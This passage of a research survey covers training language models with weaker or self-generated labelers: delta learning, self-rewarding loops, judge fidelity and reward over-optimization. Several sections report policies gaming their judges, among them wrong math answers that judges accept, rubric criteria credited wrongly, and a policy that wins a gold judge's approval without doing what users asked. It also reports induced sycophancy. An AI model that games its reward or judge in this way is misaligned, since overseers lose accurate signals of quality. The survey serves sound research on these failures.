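| Preference data | Average of the model behind the better responses | Policy after training |
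|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT baseline) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | several models | 63.0 |

The size rule mislabels some pairs because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. Its labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of the pairs comparing a 3B model's answer with a 1.5B model's. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel those pairs and trained the policy again. The policy scored 62.9, about the same as with the size rule, so a much stronger judge did not improve results on average.

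The 3B model is much better than the policy at mathematics, though, and much worse at reading comprehension, which is why their averages are close. On the MATH benchmark it scored 63.1, against the policy's 31.2, so some of the policy's improvement there (to 42.6) could be ordinary learning from a better model. The 1.5B model gives cleaner evidence because it scored 66.2 on grade-school math, well below the policy's 76.0, and training on its responses still raised the policy to 79.8.

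Pairing two weak models isn't always enough to improve the policy. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, the policy generally improved more when the quality gap between the paired models was larger, by up to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are much better than the policy's own, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behavior.

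### Why worse responses can still help

Supervised fine-tuning trains a policy to imitate a response, so a bad response makes the policy worse. DPO instead raises the probability of one response relative to another. Features the two responses share largely cancel out, so the policy learns mostly from their differences.

In a toy task by Geng and colleagues, a response counted as better if it had more sections with bold headings. A 3B Llama model wrote 5.9 of these sections on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three sections lowered the average to 4.4, while training it with DPO to prefer three sections over two raised the average to 81.1. Reversing the preference resulted in an average of 1.1, and using pairs with three sections in both responses kept it close to the original, at 6.1. No training response had more than three sections, so the model must have learned to write more headings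 from the comparison.

The toy task also shows the danger. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, and a response with 81 headings is terrible. The pairs contain no signal for when to stop adding headings.

The paper also contains a proof for a much simpler kind of model. A logistic regression classifier with parameters $\theta$ sorts points into two classes, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and the true direction $\theta^*$. A student learns to prefer the answers of a better teacher over those of a worse one. On average, each update moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. Training helps at first if

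$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle \;>\; 0.$$

Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with $\theta^*$. The student's error $e_0$ is the part of its direction perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and $e_\Delta$ is the perpendicular part of the difference between the teachers.

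If a student has 80% accuracy and its two teachers have 70% and 60%, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the first term is about 0.096. It is positive because the better teacher is closer to the truth than the worse one, even though the student is closer than both. The second term hurts only if the teachers' errors push the student further into its own error. Unrelated errors are almost at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, so this term is usually tiny, typically about 0.013 with 2,000 dimensions. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student.

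But the improvement in this example is very small. If the errors are exactly at right angles, the student can reach at most about 80.2% accuracy. Training for too long would turn the student toward the difference between the teachers, where its accuracy would be about 57%, worse than either teacher's. The proof therefore explains why training can move the student in the right direction, but not why an 8B language model gained six points. It also assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, which is doubtful for language models trained on much of the same text.

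### When the difference is mostly style

Delta learning soon became part of a full training recipe, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models. The recipe combined delta-learning pairs with pairs judged by GPT. The two kinds of data improved different skills and worked better together than either did alone. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preferred responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, so the 7B Olmo policy was learning from a much larger model rather than from weaker ones.

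That paper also reports that such pairs can make a policy more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with whatever the user says, even when the training data have nothing to do with agreeing. If the larger model is more agreeable than the smaller one, the policy can learn that difference along with the useful ones.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain why a fixed pair of models makes this likely. Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. For any such feature, the share of pairs in which it identifies the preferred response, counting ties as half, is

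$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|,$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the rates at which the two models show the feature. In this example it is 80%, so the policy can get most pairs right by learning to like bold text. More prompts don't help, because the same two models write every pair.

In the experiments, Qwen3-4B's responses were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. In a comparison dataset, where a language model judged responses from many models, the preferred response was longer in 55% of pairs. Some pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such length difference, but their responses could still be told apart by formatting. A simple classifier that saw only features like bold text and hash marks separated preferred from rejected responses well for one pair of models and perfectly for another.

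A 1B OLMo 2 policy improved by 4.8 points on average with the judged dataset but lost 0.1 with fixed pairs of models. During training, policies learned to tell preferred responses from rejected ones much more accurately with fixed pairs, but this didn't improve their benchmark scores.

This conflicts with the earlier results. Geng and colleagues raised a 7B OLMo 2 policy from 50.0 to 55.0 with one fixed pair of Qwen models, about as much as the judged OLMo 2 data did. The later study doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, because it used different policies and model pairs, and the responses in its judged dataset were also different. GPT-4o's relabeling of identical responses did isolate that effect, and the judge made no difference. The safest reading is that the method works for some pairs of models and not for others, and so far no one can reliably tell which in advance.

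Drawing responses from more models helps somewhat. When Curci and colleagues used nine models and no judge, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for a 2B Gemma policy and from 0.6 to 1.5 for a 1.5B Qwen policy, but a 7B Mistral policy didn't benefit. All three policies still did much worse than with judged data.

With nine models from different families, size no longer predicted which model's response would be better. Gemma2-2B, for example, clearly outperforms Qwen1.5-4B. The researchers instead ranked the models by benchmark scores for instruction following, mathematics and coding. Delta learning therefore still depends on someone knowing which of two models is better at the task. That is much easier than judging every response, and the method could be useful for supervising a model more capable than any available labeler. But on tasks where nobody can check the answers, it would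 be hard to know which model is better.

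## Models that label their own outputs

A policy can label its own outputs. PaLM 2 XS improved by training on its own scores, so a labeler does not have to be larger than the policy. When self-labeling works, it usually does so for a few rounds and mostly on tasks where the model identifies good answers more reliably than it writes them. It can also fail badly, because the model may make the same errors when judging answers as when writing them, and every update to the policy also changes the judge.

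### The generation-verification gap

Suppose a policy gets 40% of its math answers right. The same model then judges the answers and accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the accepted answers are right. A policy that learned to write only answers like the accepted ones could go from 40% to 57% accuracy without being given any reference solutions.

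More generally, let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $T$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $F$ the share of wrong ones. The gain from selection is

$$\frac{aT}{aT+(1-a)F} - a \;=\; \frac{a(1-a)(T-F)}{aT+(1-a)F}.$$

Its sign depends only on $T-F$, which Rad and colleagues called $J$. A judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones gives no improvement, because the share of right answers among those accepted is still 40%.

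Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this gain the generation-verification gap. For a writer $f$ and a judge $g$, which may be the same model, they define it as

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = U(f_g) - U(f),$$

where $U(f)$ is the average quality of the writer's responses and $U(f_g)$ is the average after the judge's selection. In the example the gap is 17 points. They also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement. If every prompt were like the example, the relative gap would be 17 points out of a possible 60, or 29%.

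The researchers measured the gap for pretrained Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had no instruction tuning. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem in two sets of math problems and judged each answer once. The smallest models and the older Llama 2 7B gained nothing with nearly every judging method, although they solved some of the problems. When the models reasoned in writing before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute.

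The absolute gap showed no such trend. In one comparison, Qwen2 models judged their own outputs by the probability of the word "Correct", and the gap was 5.3 points at 1.5B and 2.4 points at 72B. A larger model makes fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are harder to notice.

Song and colleagues also tested pairs in which one model wrote the answers and another judged them. The gap grew with the judge's pretraining computation and shrank as the writer's increased. This supports the premise that larger labelers are better, and suggests that supervision may help less when the model being trained is more capable than its labeler. Smaller judges produced a gain in some cases but not others, so a developer using one has to check that $T$ exceeds $F$ on the stronger model's answers.

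How much a model gains from selecting among its own answers depends on the task as well as the model. Qwen2 72B answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and selection added less than a third of a point, because a model that lacks a fact can't recognize the correct answer either. The same model solved only 8.8% of small Sudoku puzzles, but selection added 17 points. The smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing on Sudoku. Checking a filled grid is much easier than filling one, but it can still be too hard for a particular model.

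### From one selection to a loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, turned self-labeling into a repeated procedure. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of how to judge a response. After that, each round went as follows:

1. The model wrote four responses to each new prompt.
2. The same model scored every response out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
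3. The researchers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and dropped ties.
4. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The result became both writer and judge in the next round.

They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rate was 9.9% before the first round of self-labeling, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. The final result was strong for early 2024, ahead of Claude 2 at 17.2%.

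Average response length more than doubled over the same two rounds, which may account for part of the gain, since judges tend to favor long responses. The gain also did not extend to grade-school math, where accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew.

The loop trained the model to write responses but did not train it further to judge them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added that training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the starting model, wrote seven responses to each prompt and judged each response eleven times. It then acted as a "meta-judge", comparing two of its own judgments of the same response and picking the better one. DPO trained the model on pairs of responses and pairs of judgments for two rounds, then on pairs of responses alone for two more.

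To keep responses from getting longer, the researchers chose the shortest response among those with near-top scores and rejected the longest among those with near-bottom scores. They applied the same length control to the ordinary self-rewarding loop for comparison. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Stage | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.9% |
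| After fine-tuning on judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

It's less clear that better judging caused the improvement. The researchers had each model pick the best and worst of seven responses and checked whether GPT-4 agreed. Meta-Rewarding was 5 to 7 points ahead of the ordinary loop in the first two rounds, but by round 4 both had about 64% agreement. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had ranked in advance, the model's agreement rose only from 56.0% to 57.4% over the whole process, well within chance for so few pairs.

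Training also biased the judge toward high scores. The average score it gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good responses apart. After one round, the meta-judge picked the judgment that gave the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%.

In a side experiment, the researchers replaced the 8B model's own judgments with scores from Starling-RM-34B, a reward model with about four times as many parameters. After one round, the policy's win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% with self-labeling. The researchers suspect that the larger model favored long responses. The result shows that a labeler four times the policy's size can be worse than the policy itself, but one round with one reward model is weak evidence about large labelers in general.

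### What came from outside

Neither loop was closed. Yuan and colleagues measured how often their model ranked pairs of responses as human annotators had:

| Stage | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on example responses only | 65.1% |
| With judging examples added | 78.7% |
| After the first round of self-labeling | 80.4% |
| After the second round | 81.7% |

The judging examples produced 13.6 of the 16.6 points of improvement, before the model had trained on any labels of its own. The model wrote the judgments in those examples itself, but Yuan and colleagues kept only the ones whose rankings matched the human annotators', so a small amount of human data had a large effect.

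Meta-Rewarding reused the same data. Fine-tuning on it raised the starting model's score on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, from 20.6% to 24.2%. Four rounds of self-training then raised the score to 29.1%, so more than 40% of the gain came before self-training began. Later variants have kept this step. For example, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) adds 2,000 judging examples to the initial training data.

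The judge's instructions also came from outside the model. The same fine-tuned Llama 2 model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with one five-point scale but only 26.6% with another. Finding out which instructions worked required human rankings.

The experiment also used other models. Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the new prompts, Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints during training so that Yuan and colleagues could stop at a good one, and GPT-4 did most of the final evaluation. To check GPT-4's judgments, the researchers compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. They ranked the models in the same order, so the improvement was probably real.

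### Why the gains run out

A second round would raise accuracy from 57% to 73%, and a third to 84%, only if the judge in the first example kept accepting 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. In later rounds it accepts a larger share of the wrong ones, because the errors that remain after the first round are ones it accepts.

Suppose the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Once the policy writes only answers that the judge accepts, whether right or wrong, $T$ and $F$ are both 1 and the gap is zero. In practice, judges vary between attempts and the policy never learns the selection perfectly, so a small gap remains for the next round.

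Song and colleagues observed this with Qwen1.5 models of 7B to 72B on grade-school math. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and this took no longer in the larger models than in the smaller ones. When the 7B model judged answers by the probability it gave to "Correct" instead of by written reasoning, the gap nearly disappeared after one round.

The policy's accuracy can be a misleading measure of how much self-labeling achieved. In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than their gap because training also taught them to put the answer in the required format. Some of their earlier answers had been correct but were marked wrong because they weren't in that format.

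Repeated selection also made the answers less varied. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. After self-training, pass@$k$ was higher for small $k$ but lower for large $k$.

Average accuracy can rise even as the policy becomes less likely to find a right answer in many attempts. Suppose the policy solves one problem 60% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the judge favors the most common answer to each. After training, the policy always solves the first problem and never the second, so its average accuracy rises from 35% to 50%. But its chance of finding at least one right answer to the second problem in 32 attempts falls from $1-0.9^{32}$, or about 97%, to zero. Song and colleagues suggest that something like this happened because the judge failed to recognize right answers that were rare.

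The loss matters for any later training, because a better judge or a program that checks answers can only reinforce a right answer if the policy still occasionally produces one.

### When the reward is the model's own confidence

Theoretical work on self-labeling has mostly studied a simpler reward than a judge's score. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives a response:

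$$r(y\mid x) = \log \pi(y\mid x).$$

Nobody asks the model for an opinion. A response earns a high reward simply because the model was likely to write it.

The effect follows from the solution that DPO uses, in which the best policy multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With this reward, that means raising each probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescaling. If $\beta=1$ and three possible responses have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, one round squares them, giving 66%, 24% and 11% after rescaling. A second round gives 87%, 11% and 2%. The paper calls this *sharpening*.

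Sharpening can help because a model often fails to produce its most probable response. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely, and after B there is only one. The most probable full response starts with B and has a probability of 40%, but a model that always picks the most likely next word starts with A and produces a response with a probability of only 20%. Training can shift probability to the more probable response in advance, so the model no longer has to search for it. The paper proves that versions of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning achieve this under certain conditions, and reports that sharpening works better than picking the most likely next word on several reasoning tasks.

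But sharpening adds no information. If the right response in the example was the one at 30%, two rounds reduced it to 11%.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extended the analysis to repeated rounds with the same reward. Their measure of a poor starting point is

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $y^*(x)$ is its most probable response to prompt $x$. If that response has a probability of 1% on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 100. Long responses make it enormous: with 100 words at a probability of 0.9 each, it is already about 38,000.

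Fu and colleagues first prove that one round can fail when $\kappa_0$ is large compared with the number of training examples $n$. They then bound the chance that, after $T$ rounds, the model still lacks confidence in its own favorite response. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,,$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its favorite response to any prompt. The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a bad start.

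The bound as stated supports a much weaker claim. The sequence includes the starting model, so $1/c$ can't be smaller than $\kappa_0$, and the first term is at least as large as the second. Removing the second term would therefore at most halve the bound. A poor starting model still has its full effect on the bound through $c$, however many rounds follow.

Even a much stronger bound would be about confidence, not correctness, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time satisfies it perfectly.

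A judge that reads the finished response can apply a rubric or work through the problem, and it can reject the answer that the policy usually gives. The log-probability reward can't, because it always ranks the policy's most probable response first. Self-judging can therefore correct some errors that sharpening would reinforce. But the guarantees for sharpening don't apply to self-judging, so they don't explain the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model scored its own responses against a rubric.

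### Wrong answers that the judge accepts

A judge may agree with the policy even when it is free to disagree. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts without showing the correct answers to the policy or the judge. In the main experiment, a 4B model answered grade-school math problems in a terse format that left almost no room to reason. The same model accepted or rejected each answer, and DPO trained it to prefer the accepted ones.

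Over two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, but accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and other judges also accepted more of its wrong answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of three training runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
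| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

A larger judge from the same family accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers, but it still accepted most of them. Requiring three judges to agree helped only a little. When Zhou used their agreement as the training reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three, and the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

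The generation-verification gap doesn't predict this failure. Before training, the 4B judge accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Keeping only the answers it accepted would have raised accuracy from 21% to 28%, but training on its verdicts didn't raise accuracy at all. Selection works regardless of why the judge accepted an answer, but training has to generalize to new problems, and the policy can only learn what the accepted answers have in common. Here 72% of the accepted answers were wrong, so they mostly shared the trait of looking right.

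The experiment also made success unlikely. When Zhou rewarded real correctness instead of the judge's verdict, accuracy rose by only 3 points, probably because the policy couldn't reason before answering. With step-by-step reasoning, the policies started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the judge's pass rate ended only 9 to 13 points above their actual accuracy because there were fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept.

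The most useful finding is that the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. In an audit of 128 problems, Zhou first told it to recompute the answer and reject the candidate if in doubt, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write its answer down first, with the candidate still in view, it accepted 1.2%.

A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false acceptance rate should have been at most about 7%. Under the first instruction the rate was 71.9%, so the judge was not solving the problems independently, regardless of what it wrote.

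The labeler and the policy had the same parameters here, but the labeler solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, restricted to short answers, solved about 20%. The labeler was larger only in the sense that it used more computation per judgment.

That advantage disappears when the labeler can't solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou had a 1.7B model write sixteen programs per problem and compared how often the judge accepted its own pick with how often that pick passed the tests. With the 1.7B model as judge, the acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 59 points, or by 64 when the judge committed to a solution first. With an 8B judge, committing first cut the excess from 38 points to 23. The method also requires answers that can be compared exactly, which rules out essays and advice. It therefore offers little help on the problems where supervising a more capable model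 is hardest.

Reliable verdicts do not guarantee that the policy will improve. Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then rewarded the policy if the two answers matched. This method accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during the audit, but the policy's accuracy hardly changed.

These results come from a single-author preprint and are mostly on grade-school math. When Gemma 3 12B was both policy and judge, the failure occurred in only three of five runs, where the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy.

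### When training changes the judge

When a model labels its own outputs, an update that changes how it writes can also change how it judges, whereas a separate labeler stays the same throughout training. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in models of 3B to 8B parameters. They tracked the quality of the model's current answers, as judged by GPT-5, and *self-reward fidelity*, which is how often the model's own verdicts on those answers matched GPT-5's.

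On a safety task, three of the four models stayed stable or improved over three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, but the answer quality of the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. When the researchers changed only the training prompts, so that they included more cases that the model misjudged or in which it scored its answers too generously, they lowered its answer quality to between 32% and 40% and damaged the larger models as well.

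Researchers tested how reliable self-labels have to be by randomly flipping some of Llama 3.1 8B's correct verdicts. With the original verdicts, which matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, answer quality rose by 2.3 points over three rounds. At 80.6% agreement, quality barely changed. At 72.1% agreement, it fell by 13.3 points, and at 17.0% agreement, it fell from 89.9% to 11.6%.

The judge's labels were 72% accurate, which is worse than accepting every answer, since about 90% of the answers were good. Policies in earlier experiments improved when trained on much noisier labels, but most of those labels compared two responses, while this judge marked single answers. The threshold of roughly 80% is specific to this model and task, and it was different for the 3B model.

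The other reason is feedback: the judge gets worse as the policy trains on its mistakes. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. Both versions shared the same first update. After that, at 72.1% fidelity, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed with the policy and by 0.1 points when the judge was frozen. At 17.0% fidelity, the further falls were 48.8 and 6.0 points, so most of the damage came from the changing judge.

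Their remedy limits how much each update can change the judge. At the start of a round, they take 16 questions with answers and compute which changes to the parameters would alter the model's verdicts on them. If the columns of the matrix $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, and $g$ is the update that training would normally make, they use

$$\hat g = g - \alpha\, QQ^{\top} g$$

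instead. The product $QQ^{\top}g$ is the part of the update that would change the verdicts, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the method removes half of it. The rest of the update goes through unchanged.

For Llama 3.2 3B without interference, this raised the final answer quality from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below the 88.6% the model had started with. The three stable models scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than with ordinary training. So the method mostly prevents harm, and self-labeling still didn't improve the weakest model.

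In one test, using a frozen copy of the model as the judge gave much of the same protection as the researchers' method. When they reordered the prompts to mislead Qwen2.5 7B, its answer quality fell from 86.6% to 81.7% with their method and to 79.4% with the frozen copy. Keeping a copy is far simpler and needs no larger model. But it can't correct the errors the model began with, which the researchers could find only by comparing the model's verdicts with GPT-5's. A developer whose model is more capable than any available judge would need human labels or checkable tasks for that comparison.

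## What happens when a policy is optimized hard against its labeler

The claim that developers can't safely train a policy past its labeler rests on the prediction that, with enough training, the policy will find responses that the labeler scores too highly. Experiments since 2022 mostly support this prediction. But this also happens when the labeler is larger than the policy, so requiring a larger labeler doesn't prevent it.

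### A gold judge in place of people

Measuring over-optimization with people is expensive because they would have to grade the policy repeatedly during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the measure of true quality. They had this gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained reward models of 3M to 3B parameters on the labels, and then optimized a 1.2B policy against each one. This let them track the gold score alongside the score that training was raising.

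They optimized in two ways, by best-of-$n$ selection from $n$ sampled responses and by reinforcement learning. They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing from 1,000 responses gives $d \approx 2.4$. The gold score $R$, set to zero for the starting policy, followed two simple curves:

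$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

In both formulas, $a$ governs the early rise and $b$ the later decline, and the values of $a$ and $b$ depend on the method. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it also predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite, but it fits well at larger $d$.

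The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

### Where the curves peak

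The best place to stop is where the slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R^* = b\,e^{a/b-1}.$$

With illustrative values of $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at 0.8 when $d = 2$. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 148 responses. Choosing from 60,000 responses raises $d$ to about 3.16 and lowers the gold score to 0.53, even though the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Halving $b$ would double the peak gold score to 1.6, but reaching it would require choosing from about 24 million responses.

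For both methods, $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly depended on size, so the benefit of a larger reward model came almost entirely from a smaller $b$. With $a = 0.6$, lowering $b$ from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the peak from about 1.0 to 1.5 and moves it from a KL divergence of 16 to one of 55. That is a large benefit, but it only postpones the decline, because the curve has a peak for any positive $b$.

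Gao, Schulman and Hilton trace the two parts of the curve to different kinds of error. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Then the share of any rise in the score that reflects true quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of each gain is real. This kind of noise slows improvement but never reverses it, so the decline must come from other errors. The researchers attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. The labeler in the earlier example, which always prefers longer summaries, has this weakness.

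### When the policy is larger

Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized a 6B policy and a 1.2B policy against the same 12M reward model, which had one five-hundredth of the larger policy's parameters. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was nearly the same for both. The researchers had expected the larger policy to over-optimize sooner because it would be better at exploiting the reward model. The 6B policy did start with a higher gold score and gain less. Results were similar with a 3B reward model.

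The researchers tested only two policy sizes, and they warn against extrapolating. None of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they expect their curves may not hold for models that are.

Newer results are mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 7B, 14B and 32B parameters on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question, and a panel of three stronger models checked its decisions. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected about 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. That share rose by about 25 percentage points over training at all three policy sizes.

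Raychev and colleagues, by contrast, found that the largest policy peaked first. They trained story-writing policies with a 4B judge that reasoned before answering. According to their gold judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still close to their best after about 460 steps, while the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. The 8B policy still had the highest peak, and it may have peaked earliest only because it moved further from its starting point with each step. A developer who trains a more capable model with a small labeler could therefore get a better policy than from a smaller model, but might have less time to notice that quality has started to fall.

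### Larger judges delay the decline

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7B to 14B parameters on about 164,000 of these scored responses. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for up to 1,200 steps.

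When the judge gave a score immediately, most policies eventually earned its maximum score of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, as the earlier curves would suggest, but none of these judges prevented it. The fall occurred even when a 14B judge trained the 4B policy, which was less than a third of its size.

The policy's peak quality still matters to developers who stop training before quality declines. In *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025), replacing a 1.5B reward model with a 7B one raised a 7B policy's score on a set of math problems from 73.8% to 77.6%. So developers have good reason to use a larger labeler when they can, but no good reason to assume they can train against it indefinitely.

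### Judges that reason first

Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained judges to reason in writing before scoring. These judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), then learned to predict its scores through reinforcement learning. With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the policies' gold scores kept rising until the end of training. A 1.7B reasoning judge did better than its non-reasoning counterpart, but its policies' gold scores eventually fell.

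The amount of reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained three versions of the 8B judge on short, medium and long reasoning by the gold judge. The resulting judges wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens per judgment, and their agreement with the gold judge was 79.88, 85.99 and 89.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Policies trained with the short-reasoning judge over-optimized more severely than those trained with the medium-reasoning judge, and the long-reasoning judge produced the strongest policies of the three on average.

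| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.82 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.72 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.99 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.94 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled, high effort | 89.34 | kept rising |

Agreement on a fixed test set didn't predict how well a judge would work in training. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies still exploited it. The undistilled 8B judge and the distilled 4B judge had almost the same agreement, but their policies' gold scores moved in opposite directions.

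The same was true of judges that compared two responses. An 8B judge that answered immediately picked the same response as the gold judge in 90.0% of test pairs, yet the policy trained on it over-optimized severely. PaLM 2 XS's labels were far noisier, but they had improved a policy over a limited amount of training. A labeler's accuracy on ordinary responses helps predict whether training will start in the right direction, but it is a poor guide to how the labeler will judge the unusual responses that a policy may produce after a thousand steps.

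### How the gold judge was misled

Part of the rise in gold scores did not reflect better responses. When Liu, Yu and colleagues read responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to win approval without doing what users asked, and that the gold judge gave these responses high scores. Progress had been slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then became much faster, which suggests that the policies had discovered a strategy that worked. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to counter this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

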